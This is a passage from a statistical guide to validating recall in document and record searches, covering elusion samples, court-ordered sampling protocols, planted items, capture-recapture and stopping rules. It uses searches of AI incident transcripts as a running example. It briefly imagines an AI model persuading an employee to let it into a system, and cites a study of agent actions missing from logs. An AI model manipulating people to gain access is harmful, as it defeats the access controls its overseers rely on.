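### Treating an estimated total as known

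Some recall calculations use an earlier estimate of prevalence in place of a count of the finds. Ahmadia and colleagues do this in the example that gave a recall of 67% and an interval of 41% to 83%. Their collection has 500,000 documents, and an initial random sample suggests that 2%, or 10,000, are relevant. The review selects 8,500 documents and discards 491,500. A sample of 1,500 discards contains ten relevant ones, so the review missed about 3,290, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900. They then calculate recall by treating the 10,000 as known:

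recall ≈ 1 − 3,290 ÷ 10,000 = 67%

But the total of 10,000 relevant documents is also an estimate, and their interval doesn't include its uncertainty. They don't give the size of the initial sample, but if it was also 1,500 documents and 30 were relevant, the total could be anywhere from about 6,800 to 14,200. Even if exactly 3,290 relevant documents were missed, recall could then range from 51% to 77%.

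The calculation also leaves out what the team could easily learn about the 8,500 selected documents. If the total is fixed at 10,000, the lower limit of 41% implies that only 4,100 of the selected documents are relevant (48% precision), and the upper limit of 83% implies that 8,280 are (97% precision). A sample of a few hundred selected documents would show which is closer. If it confirmed that about 6,710 were relevant, as the team's estimates imply, and the range for the missed documents stayed the same, recall would be between 6,710 ÷ 12,610 and 6,710 ÷ 8,430, or about 53% to 80%.

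About 15 points of the 42-point interval come from the way Ahmadia and colleagues calculated recall. Low prevalence explains much of the interval's width, but not all of it is "an unavoidable consequence of low richness", as they call it. A team that already has a discard sample should combine it with a count or sample of the finds, and use the early prevalence estimate only for planning and as a rough check.

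### Misses among the records people read

Counting the finds and sampling only the unread records produces a different error. Suppose staff read the 5,000 flagged records and mark 4,000 as relevant and 1,000 as irrelevant, but 200 of the records they reject are relevant and 200 of those they accept are not. The process then found 3,800 relevant records and missed 980, made up of the 200 that staff rejected and the 780 in the discard set. Recall is 79.5%, but the formula gives 84% because it counts all 4,000 accepted records as finds and omits the 200 relevant records that staff rejected.

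The gap between the usual estimate and actual recall can be much larger. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, describes a hypothetical review of five million documents in which reviewers accept 250,000, reject 750,000 and leave four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so the usual calculation gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But further samples show that only 90% of the accepted documents are relevant, and that 40% of the rejected ones are. The review therefore found 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

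The real cases Forrest cites support the same conclusion as his example, although he chose an extreme error rate for it and advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared the two calculations on a set of 169,000 documents. In five instances, sampling only the unread documents gave recall estimates between 16 and 36 percentage points higher than sampling all the groups, including one where the estimates were 91% and 55%. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues reported in a June 2026 study for the law firm Redgrave that a TAR 2 tool showed 100% recall on a sample of its discards. An expert who labelled a random sample of the full collection, without knowing how the process had classified each document, put recall at 64%. Some of that difference may reflect disagreement between the expert and the original reviewers over borderline documents,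 but a sample of unread documents couldn't have revealed the difference, whatever its cause.

A sample of the whole collection avoids the problem because it includes documents that people read and rejected. When relevant items are rare, sampling each group of documents separately takes less review work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required this in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Its order divides the documents into three groups and sets a sample size for each.

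| Group | Sample if the review used TAR | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Read and marked as irrelevant | 500 | 2,500 |
| Excluded by the software without being read | 2,000 | none |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The party that ran the search combines the samples into one batch with no sign of where each document came from or how it was labelled before. A lawyer who knows the case then labels the whole batch. The lawyer may have worked on the original review but must not see the earlier labels, because knowing that every document in a sample was previously judged irrelevant can bias the lawyer's judgment.

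Afterward, the party gives the other side a table of all 3,000 documents, listing each one's group and new label, and copies of the relevant documents it had missed, except legally privileged ones. The two sides can then discuss the recall estimate and whether the missed documents contain anything new or important.

Here is how the calculation would work for the incident records, using the staff errors described above.

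| Group | Records | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by staff | 4,000 | 475 of 500 | 3,800 |
| Rejected by staff | 1,000 | 100 of 500 | 200 |
| Discarded unread | 195,000 | 8 of 2,000 | 780 |

Recall is 3,800 ÷ 4,780, or 79.5%, which corrects the earlier overestimate. The interval is still wide, from roughly 69% to 88% based on the eight unread records alone. The fixed sample of 3,000 removes the bias from ignoring the rejected records, but it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate when relevant records are rare.

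Other courts have followed the order. ACEDS reports that in litigation against Uber over sexual assaults, the court rejected a plan to sample only the unread documents and required samples of the same sizes from the same three groups. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in 2025, a judge reluctantly imposed the other side's method on the searching party because of concern that the party's own plan would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

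The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois defined the collection as the documents left after keyword filtering and other culling. A team that copies the protocol and wants to measure end-to-end recall should therefore also sample the filtered-out records as a fourth group.

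## Testing for rare and critical items

When relevant items are rare, a sample from the discard set often contains none, even though the full set may still hold many. Lawyers can present such a result in court as evidence that a review worked. Ahmadia and colleagues cite two federal rulings from Illinois, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), that describe elusion tests, which sample the discard set, as a means of validation. This evidence is weakest when a single miss would do serious harm.

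### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a team reads 3,000 items drawn at random from a discard set of one million and finds nothing relevant. If elusion were 1%, a clean sample of that size would be practically impossible, so the team can rule out 1%. The highest elusion it can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. With e for elusion and n for the sample size:

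(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 items, the upper limit is 0.1%, so there could still be up to about 1,000 misses in the million.

If the search found 4,000 relevant items, recall would then be at least 80%, but if it found only 100, recall could be as low as 9%. If the sample contains one relevant item instead of none, the upper limit on elusion rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16%.

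Like the normal approximation, a bootstrap treats a result with no errors as certain. It redraws the sample many times to see how much the result varies, but if the sample contains no errors, every redraw gives the same result and the interval has no width. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used an AI model to search Texas police reports for crashes that involved a pregnant person, and people who checked a sample of the model's answers found no false positives. Rafe and Das avoided an interval of no width by starting from half an error and half a correct answer, the same weak assumption that Webber recommends for recall.

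### Ruling out a handful of misses

For critical items, the team needs to know the number of misses, not their share of the discard set. Suppose the discard set contains k of them, and the team reads a random share f of the set. Each missed item has a chance of 1 − f of staying outside the sample, so the chance that all k stay outside is about (1 − f)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the share the team has to read, without finding any, to rule out k or more misses with 95% confidence:

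f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Misses to rule out | Share of the discard set to read | Items to read in a set of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100 or more | 3% | 29,500 |
| 10 or more | 26% | 259,000 |
| 5 or more | 45% | 451,000 |
| 2 or more | 78% | 776,000 |
| 1 or more | 95% | 950,000 |

The top row is the rule of three again. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the discard set, so ruling out ten misses requires sampling about 26% of the set, whether it holds ten thousand items or hundreds of millions.

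A random sample of 3,000 from a million has a 0.3% chance of including a particular missed item. If one overlooked provision or transcript would make the search a failure, random sampling can't rule that out unless reviewers read almost everything. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every relevant item they read. If they overlook one in ten, even reading the whole set leaves a 10% chance of missing a single critical item.

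Reading every item in the riskiest groups leaves fewer items to sample. A team can also try to learn more from each item it reads, but every method for this adds an assumption.

### Sampling where misses are likely

Missed items often have scores just below the tool's cutoff. The team can sample items in this range more heavily, then weight each sampled item by the number of items it represents.

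In the earlier example of incident records, the tool discarded 195,000 records, about 780 of them relevant. Suppose 700 of those misses are among 5,000 borderline records and the other 80 are scattered among 190,000 low-scoring records. The team again labels 1,500 records, but divides them differently.

| Discarded records | Number | Sampled | Weight of each | Relevant ones expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
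| Borderline | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 70 |
| Low score | 190,000 | 1,000 | 190 | 0.4 |

The estimate for the borderline records is 70 × 10, or 700 misses. It is based on about 70 relevant records, whereas the simple random sample of 1,500 contained six. The low-score sample will probably contain none, but by the rule of three there could still be as many as 570 misses in that group. A single relevant record in that sample would add 190 to the estimate.

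*Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) used a classifier to choose texts for a count of Swedish hate crimes. The estimates varied much less than those from simple random samples, but a few were far too high, which can happen when a single item is heavily weighted.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security audit of add-on packages for AI agents, oversampled packages that contained scripts and rare kinds of vulnerability, so its unweighted results overstated how common vulnerabilities were. In the raw sample, 38.7% of packages were vulnerable. Weighting reduced the figure to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% from an automated scan of the full set.

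Weights can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that samples posts every day to estimate the share of views that goes to rule-breaking posts. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but a small constant keeps the chance above zero for every post. The risk score affects which posts are sampled but not how they are labeled, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

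Uneven weights also make some estimates less precise. By the formula Pinterest uses, the 1,500 labels in the example are equivalent to only about 1,050 from a simple random sample for measuring anything unrelated to the score. The method helps only if the tool gives most of its misses a borderline score. If the tool fails to recognize some kind of incident, those records will have low scores, and the team will read fewer of them than before.

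A team can also have a second model read far more of the discard set than people could. Rafe and Das started with 5,018,079 police narratives. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 of them, and their model classified 5,333 of those as relevant. The model then read 499,306 of the unflagged narratives, about one in ten, and people checked every one it scored as positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 relevant crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577, which suggests the keywords missed only 2–3%.

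The human check was necessary because false positives quickly outnumber true ones when relevant items are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items are relevant, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positives wrong. But people checked only what the model had selected, so the estimate leaves out any narrative that both the keywords and the model missed.

### Planting known items

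A team can put known relevant items into the collection before the search and count how many the tool returns. If the tool's recall for such items were only 95%, its chance of finding all 59 would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Finding all 59 therefore supports a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, the tool must find all 29 of 29 items to support 90% recall, and all 299 of 299 to support 99%. If the tool misses one item, the team needs 92 out of 93 to support 95%.

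Planting test items takes little work because nobody has to read the discard set, and the number of planted items doesn't depend on how rare the real ones are. It may be the only practical way to estimate recall for critical items, but the estimate applies only to items like those planted.

Recall can differ greatly between kinds of item. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a company that sells a code scanner, compared the security flaws that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found with the scanner's own list. The model's average recall was 100% for ten of the 17 kinds of flaw and 0% for four others. A team that planted only one kind could therefore have measured 100%, if it chose flaws that let attackers inject database commands, or 0%, if it chose cases of data sent over insecure connections. Some of the "missed" flaws may be false alarms by the scanner, but a single average would hide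 the differences between kinds either way. To claim 95% recall for each of several kinds, a team needs about 59 planted items of each.

Recall can also fall as the number of items in a file rises. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when each file of C code contained one, 62% when each contained three and 46% when each contained nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) reports the same pattern across 20,000 files. Current models probably do better than Llama-3.3, which dates from 2024, but a team that tests a tool by planting one duty in each statute still can't assume the same recall for a statute with 30.

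Invented items are also likely to be too obvious. Someone who writes a fake accident report will probably use the word "accident", which the people involved in the STAIRS case avoided. Software researchers have dealt with this by planting real mistakes. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe an experiment by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. In each document, the researchers had put back 15 to 29 defects that its writers had originally made or that others had detected later in development. An investigator could plant transcripts of past break-ins, with the names and dates changed. Whoever prepares them shouldn't have seen the tool's prompt, and the team has to remove them afterward so that nobody mistakes them for new incidents.

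### Comparing independent searches

If two separate searches return mostly the same items, there may be little left to find. Suppose search A finds 60 relevant items and search B finds 50, with 40 in common, so together they have found 70. B found 40 of A's 60 items, or two-thirds. If A's finds are a fair sample of everything relevant, B found about two-thirds of everything, and its 50 finds imply a total of 75:

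total ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The two searches would then have missed about five items, for a combined recall of 70 ÷ 75, or 93%. Douglas Chapman's correction for small numbers also gives an estimate of about 75. The upper end of its 95% interval is about 81, which would mean a recall of 87%. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and checking how many in the next catch are marked. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

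The estimate depends on the searches being independent. Suppose there are really 100 relevant items, and 25 of them are a kind that neither search can find. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, so the team could not detect the error from them. It would still estimate 75 relevant items and report a recall of 93%, when the actual recall was 70%.

This can happen even when each search has some chance of finding every item. Suppose 50 of the 100 items are easy and each search finds 90% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each search finds 30%. Even if the searches miss items independently, each finds 60 items, with about 45 in common, so together they find about 75. The estimated total is 80, which makes the estimated recall 75 ÷ 80, or 94%, while the true recall is 75%.

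Other problems can make recall look too low. If one search tends to find what the other misses, the overlap is small and the estimated total is too high. False matches also inflate the estimate, because an irrelevant item that one search wrongly counts as a find is unlikely to appear in the other. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which a compiled index recorded every use of one part of the proof by another. They compared that index with a simple text search whose precision was 82%, and the estimated total was 1.22 times the true one. When one list is complete and correct, the estimated total is always the true total divided by the other list's precision, whatever that list's recall.

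For AI tools, the more serious risk is that different tools miss the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Neither paper tested document search, but both give reason to doubt that two models from different companies search independently.

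Running one model twice is worse, even if the results differ enough to look like separate searches. Snyk (2026) reports that across five repeated scans, 80 of the 161 findings that weren't on the scanner's list appeared in only one run. Yet the model's average recall for four kinds of flaw was zero, so combining all five runs would still have missed them.

### How well the estimates worked in tests

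The clearest test of independence with AI records is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026). Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while interrupting the systems that forwarded two of the logs. A separate program kept the true count, which averaged about 330 actions per run. Both logs missed an average of 56 of the same actions per run. An estimate from these two logs alone accounted for fewer than two of those 56, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

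Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the session, such as edited files or sent messages. This record missed any changes that an agent later overwrote or undid, but the interruptions didn't affect it. With the record added, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures would make the result 269 of 300.

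In further tests with simulated losses, the estimate failed with no visible sign. When actions that left no trace in the final record were also a fifth more likely to be missing from the logs, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In one setting, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced how often the interval contained the true value from 95% to 40%. Investigators who count incidents will often have to match them in this looser way. Theodoro concludes that people can judge whether such an estimate is reliable only by examining how the records were produced. For a search of transcripts, this suggests comparing the AI tool's finds with evidence that doesn't depend on a model reading text, such as complaints from affected companies or network logs.

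With more than two searches, a team can use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, which needs only the number of relevant items that exactly one search found and the number that exactly two found:

missed ≈ (found once)² ÷ (2 × found twice)

If many items turned up once and few turned up twice, many more probably didn't turn up at all. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. If each item turns up m times on average, the probabilities of zero, one and two finds are e^−m, m × e^−m and m² × e^−m ÷ 2. Squaring the probability of one find and dividing by twice the probability of two finds gives exactly the probability of none. When some items are harder to find than others, the formula gives a minimum for the number missed, so the recall calculated from it is a maximum.

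*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes a search in which four different machine-learning models and a random sampler took turns choosing documents for a reviewer. In one collection of 2,481 documents, 120 were relevant, and the reviewer had seen 92 of them after 500 decisions. Of those 92, 40 had been found by exactly one of the five searchers, 33 by exactly two, and 19 by three or more. The estimated number missed was 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 24, which gave an estimated total of 116 relevant documents, with an interval of 103 to 145.

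That estimate was close, but the method was less dependable across 94 collections with 30 runs each. Bron and colleagues stopped each review when estimated recall reached a target. With a 95% target and recall calculated cautiously from the upper end of the interval for the total, the reviews reached 95% recall in only 70% of runs. With a 100% target, they found every relevant item in 53%. When recall was calculated from the estimated total instead of the upper end, the reviews met the 95% target in only 10% of runs. One reason is probably that the software checked estimated recall after every ten decisions, so a review could end as soon as that figure happened to be too high.

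The failures were mostly small, since average recall with the cautious 95% target was 96%. A competing method based on weighted random sampling met the same target in 89% of runs, but reviewers had to read 74% of the documents instead of 40%. Chao's estimator could be a sensible compromise when missing a few marginal documents doesn't matter, but it isn't adequate for critical items, because it found everything in about half of its attempts at 100%.

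Few tests so far have used language models as the searchers. Theodoro cites two from 2026. Hirashima used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audits were, treating each angle of the audit as a separate search. Kansal compared several models acting as judges to estimate the number of labeling errors in a dataset. The intervals were valid but too wide to improve on counting the errors the judges had found.

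### Kinds of item nobody anticipated

An investigator looking for break-ins might think of stolen passwords and software flaws, but not of a model that persuades an employee to let it in. Suppose ten of 195,000 discarded transcripts show this kind of persuasion, and the tool gave all ten low scores. A simple random sample of 1,500 has about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and the sample that concentrated on borderline items has about a 5% chance.

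Those chances are small, but a random sample at least gives every item a known chance of selection, including kinds of item nobody anticipated. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the total number of missed items of all kinds, as long as readers recognize a missed item when they see one. A reader who follows the written definition strictly might mark the persuaded employee as irrelevant, so the team should ask readers to set aside anything that looks serious, even if the definition doesn't cover it.

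A team can't plant an item of a kind it hasn't thought of, but it can approximate this by removing one known kind of break-in from the prompt and its examples, planting transcripts of that kind, and checking whether the tool still finds them. Repeating this for each known kind would show how well the tool finds unfamiliar cases, although a kind nobody has thought of may be more unusual than any of them.

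Comparing searches helps only if at least one of them can find the new kind of item. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's formula to repeated sampling and states that its estimates cover what the chosen sampling process hasn't yet drawn, "not what no sampling process could ever find".

A related calculation, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the approximate chance that the next relevant item will be of a new kind. The team sorts the relevant items it has by kind, counts those that are the only one of their kind, and divides by the total number of relevant items. If there are six among 200, the estimate is 3%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply this to software defects reported by test users and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally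 common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% against a true figure of 7.7%, but it was too low in 43% of samples.

The calculation also assumes that the next item comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the investigator uses transcripts that the tool returned, the estimate applies to the next transcript it returns, not to the ones it discards. To learn about the whole collection, the investigator needs relevant items from a random sample of it, and there may be very few. The earlier sample of 1,900 incident records contained about 45 relevant ones. A kind of record that makes up 5% of all relevant records would have a one-in-ten chance of not appearing among those 45.

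## Choosing a cutoff and deciding when to stop

Every search has a line between the items it keeps and the items it discards. The line is a cutoff score if a language model scores every item, or the place where people stop reading if they read items in ranked order. Teams usually choose it by looking at the results so far. This makes it easy to overestimate recall, because a line chosen for its good recall on some items will usually have lower recall on the rest.

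### When a language model classifies every item once

Suppose the developer with 200,000 incident records, about 2.4% of them relevant, wants a language model to classify each one. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend developing the prompt, validating it, applying it to the whole collection and then validating the final result. In more detail, the team would:

1. Write instructions as specific as those it would give to human reviewers.
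2. Tune them on a small, varied set of labeled records, reading the model's errors and revising the wording.
3. Freeze everything that affects the answers, including the instructions, the model version, its settings, the way long records are split and the cutoff.
4. Test the frozen version on a fresh random sample, and go back to tuning if it fails.
5. Run it on all 200,000 records.
6. Validate the final result, including any changes that people made to the model's answers.

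The tuning set can't also be used as the test set because the team chose the prompt that did best on it. Suppose the team tries ten prompts, each with a true recall of 80%, on a set with 50 relevant records. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would find about 44 of the 50 on average, an apparent recall of 88%. Real prompts share many errors, which reduces this effect. But the team also rewrites the prompt to catch the particular records it missed, which raises the apparent recall further.

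For the same reason, whoever writes the prompt shouldn't label the test records or learn what is in them. A revised prompt needs a fresh test sample, just as after a failed final validation.

Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 documents are usually enough for the test if relevant ones aren't too rare. Here, 1,000 records would contain only about 24 relevant ones. If the model found 20 of them, estimated recall would be 83%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 95%. A test this size can reveal a bad prompt before the team pays for the full run, but the final validation needs a larger sample.

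Medical researchers have tested language models in a similar way for systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026), researchers refined prompts on sets of five studies, prioritizing recall, and then applied them to five reviews. When the models screened titles and abstracts, recall was 90–100% for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash but 77–89% for Qwen 2.5. These are older models, and each review contained only 20 to 70 eligible studies. Even a model that found all 20 studies in the smallest set could have a true recall of 86% on similar studies.

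### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of instructions, model, settings and collection. Rewording the instructions can change the result a great deal. *PARIS* (2026) cites Delgado-Chaves and colleagues' evaluation of 18 language models on three reviews, in which performance depended strongly on the wording of the eligibility criteria.

A new model version can make an old cutoff unsafe. *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* (2025) reports scores from three versions of OpenAI's GPT for 11,984 abstracts. With the first version, a cutoff of 0.4 excluded a relevant study. With the two later versions, the first such error came at 0.7. A cutoff of 0.6, which was safe with either later version, would therefore have lost relevant studies with the first. The later versions did better in this case, but a team can't count on every update improving its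 own search.

The collection can change too. If the developer adds 50,000 records from a new product, the old test sample contains none of them, so the team can sample the new records as a separate group.

When only the prompt or model has changed, the team can retest with less labeling. It runs both versions on the same collection and labels a random sample of the records where they disagree, since only those records can change recall. Suppose the old version found 4,000 of an estimated 4,780 relevant records. If the new version misses about 100 of those but finds about 150 relevant records that the old one missed, recall rises from 84% to about 85%. This method works only if the original estimate was sound.

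The team also has to know when something has changed. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a screening tool that logs the model name, settings, prompt version, criteria and time of each run. A person confirms the cutoff after seeing the scores, so a team using the tool should validate only once the cutoff is final. A log won't show a change that the provider makes to a model without renaming it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends checking a sample of the model's decisions to catch such changes. It also recommends running the model several times so that people can review any item on which the runs disagree. The sample should include items that every run rejected, because a model can make the same mistake each time.

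### Rules of thumb for ranked review

Yang and colleagues sort the rules for stopping a ranked review into three families. Rules of thumb use only the labels that the review produces anyway. Sample-based rules use a separate random sample. Interventional rules change how the review selects items so that reviewers can estimate recall from its labels.

The simplest rule of thumb is to stop when the yield falls. If only one item in 50 is relevant in the latest batch, finding the next one will mean reading about 50 more. That may be a good reason to stop in a lawsuit, where the cost has to be proportionate. But if 20,000 unread items contain relevant ones at the same rate, the search has missed about 400.

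Another common rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant items. If 1% of the unread items are relevant and the ranking no longer separates them from the rest, there is a 60% chance that the next 50 items will all be irrelevant. The SAFE procedure, which *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026) partly adopts, also requires reviewers to read a minimum share of the collection before stopping. *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* (2025) points out that the same rule may still stop a review too early when the ranking is poor and too late when it is good.

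The knee method plots relevant items found against items read and looks for the bend where the curve flattens. Once the review has found at least 150 relevant items, it stops when the yield (relevant items per item read) before the bend is at least six times the yield after it. If it has found fewer, the required ratio is higher. The review must also cover at least 1,000 items before stopping.

One rule is to stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found. A sample of 2,399 documents is large enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points. The number became part of the rule because it was familiar to lawyers, although the original calculation had nothing to do with when to stop a ranked review.

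Many published reviews don't explain their rule for stopping. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 research syntheses in which software had excluded records automatically, and 57 did not state a stopping criterion.

### Stopping at the first good estimate

A random sample seems to offer an easy way to decide when to stop. Before the review, the team labels random records until it has 50 relevant ones, which it hides from the reviewers. After each batch, the team counts how many of the 50 the review has reached. When the count gets to 40, estimated recall is 80% and the review stops.

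A common rule is to stop the review as soon as estimated recall reaches a target, such as 80%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) prove in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this rule stops too early on average. The estimate is sometimes above the true recall and sometimes below it, so a team that keeps checking is more likely to stop when the estimate is too high. A single check at a point fixed in advance would not have this bias.

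The size of the bias follows from how random items are spread through a ranking. A review that stops at the 40th of 50 random relevant items has found, on average, 40/51, or 78%, of all the relevant items. With a sample of ten, it stops at the eighth, and average recall is 8/11, or 73%. The average shortfall is small for the larger sample, but individual reviews vary, and 58% of them would stop below 80% recall, compared with 68% for the smaller sample. A confidence interval calculated from the same sample has the same bias, so the team needs a fresh sample for its final report.

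Sampling the discard set until a sample contains nothing relevant has the same flaw as retesting a search until it passes. Some teams review until the yield is low, then sample the unread items and accept the result if the sample is clean. Otherwise they use the sample as training data, review more items and sample again. With an elusion of 0.4% and samples of 300 items, the first sample has about a 30% chance of being clean. If the extra review between samples barely lowers elusion, the chance of getting at least one clean sample in three attempts is about 66%.

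### The Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound

Lewis and colleagues avoid this bias by deciding beforehand how many of the hidden relevant items the review must find. Their rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB), allows the team to check as often as it likes.

Suppose the target is 80% recall and the hidden sample contains 14 relevant items. If the review continued to the end, one particular item would bring recall up to 80%. The review can stop too early only if all 14 hidden items come before that one. Each has a chance of less than 80% of doing so, and the chance that all 14 do is therefore less than:

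0.8^14 ≈ 4.4%

When the review has found all 14, the team can reject a recall below 80% at 95% confidence. Thirteen wouldn't be enough, because 0.8^13 is 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit. Checking often doesn't increase the risk of stopping too early, because the stopping point depends only on where the last of the 14 lies in the ranking.

With a larger sample, the review can leave some of the hidden items unfound. For a sample of r relevant items and a target recall of t, the team needs the smallest number j for which:

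sum from k = j to r of C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≤ 0.05

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The sum is the chance that at least j of the r items come before the review reaches its target. With 22 items and a target of 80%, the chance of 21 or more is 4.8%, so the review can stop after finding 21.

The table shows the requirement for several sample sizes, with the average recall at the stopping point and the number of records the developer would have to label to find the sample.

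| Relevant items in sample | Number the review must find | Average recall when it stops | Random records to label at 2.4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 580 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 920 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 2,080 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 6,580 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 19,040 |

All five samples give the same guarantee of 80% recall. The larger ones let the review stop sooner, which can save more reading than the sampling requires, because the last relevant items in a ranking tend to be far apart. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 news stories. For one topic, where 3% of the stories were relevant, the worst of 100 runs with a sample of 14 required 152,324 readings, almost the whole collection. Of the four sample sizes they compared for that topic, 129 required the fewest readings in the worst case.

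The smallest sample required the least reading for a topic with a prevalence of 0.24%. Finding each relevant item for the sample took about 410 readings, and the ranking was good enough to reach every relevant story quickly. Searches for AI incidents may often have similarly low prevalence. Some intermediate sample sizes are a poor choice. A sample of 21 relevant items takes more reading than one of 14 but still requires the review to find every item, whereas a sample of 22 allows one miss.

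The guarantee requires a random, correctly labeled sample and a ranking that is independent of that sample. If the software learns from the hidden items, or a searcher knows what they contain, the review will probably reach them sooner than other relevant items.

The same rule can set a cutoff when a language model has already scored every item. With 50 relevant items in a random sample, the team finds the 45th-highest score among them and keeps everything in the collection with that score or higher. Recall is then at least 80% with 95% confidence. Keeping every item tied at the cutoff can only raise recall.

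Some tools offer very few cutoffs. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed the Redgrave study and complained that Relativity's generative AI tool had only two usable settings, strict and liberal, with no principled way to choose between them. A random sample can at least show whether a setting meets a minimum recall. In that study, an expert found 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000, and the liberal setting caught 64, for a recall of 88%. QBCB would require 65 to certify 80% recall, one more than the liberal setting caught.

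### Continuing until a target set is found

QBCB generalizes the target method, an earlier rule described in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016). The team finds ten relevant documents by random sampling, hides them, and continues the ranked review until it has found all ten. Cormack and Grossman prove that at least 95% of such reviews reach at least 70% recall. Lewis and colleagues later showed that nine documents are enough for that guarantee, since 0.7^9 is about 4%, below the 5% failure rate it allows, and that ten guarantee slightly more than 74% recall at the same reliability.

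Cormack and Grossman simulated reviews for 555 topics in eight test collections and compared the target method with the knee method.

| Collection | Target method: topics reaching 70% recall | Target method: average documents read | Knee method: topics reaching 70% recall | Knee method: average documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, hacker forums and local news | 100% | 44,079 | 93% | 5,244 |
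| Emails of a state governor | 100% | 119,644 | 100% | 172,774 |
| News stories, topics with at most 610 relevant | 98% | 133,788 | 100% | 3,857 |
| 2004 test of difficult searches | 89% | 169,907 | 100% | 7,575 |

The target method required a lot of reading when relevant documents were rare, because finding ten at random could mean reading most of the collection. It also fell below its guaranteed 95% in the 2004 collection, and the paper doesn't explain why. The knee method usually required far less reading, and its average recall was at least 93% in each of the eight collections.

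These results favor the knee method, a rule of thumb, over the target method, which has a proof. But Cormack and Grossman tuned the knee method for their own ranking software and noted that its performance with other systems was still unknown. Their proof for the target method applies to any ranking that is independent of the hidden documents.

The target method is also sensitive to labeling errors. If someone wrongly marks one of the ten documents as relevant, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the review will continue through thousands of irrelevant documents to reach it. With a larger sample and QBCB, the review can stop without finding that document.

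### Changing the review to produce an estimate

A hidden sample requires people to read many irrelevant items before the main review begins. The AutoStop method avoids this by estimating the total number of relevant documents while selecting documents for people to read (Li and Kanoulas, 2020, *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*).

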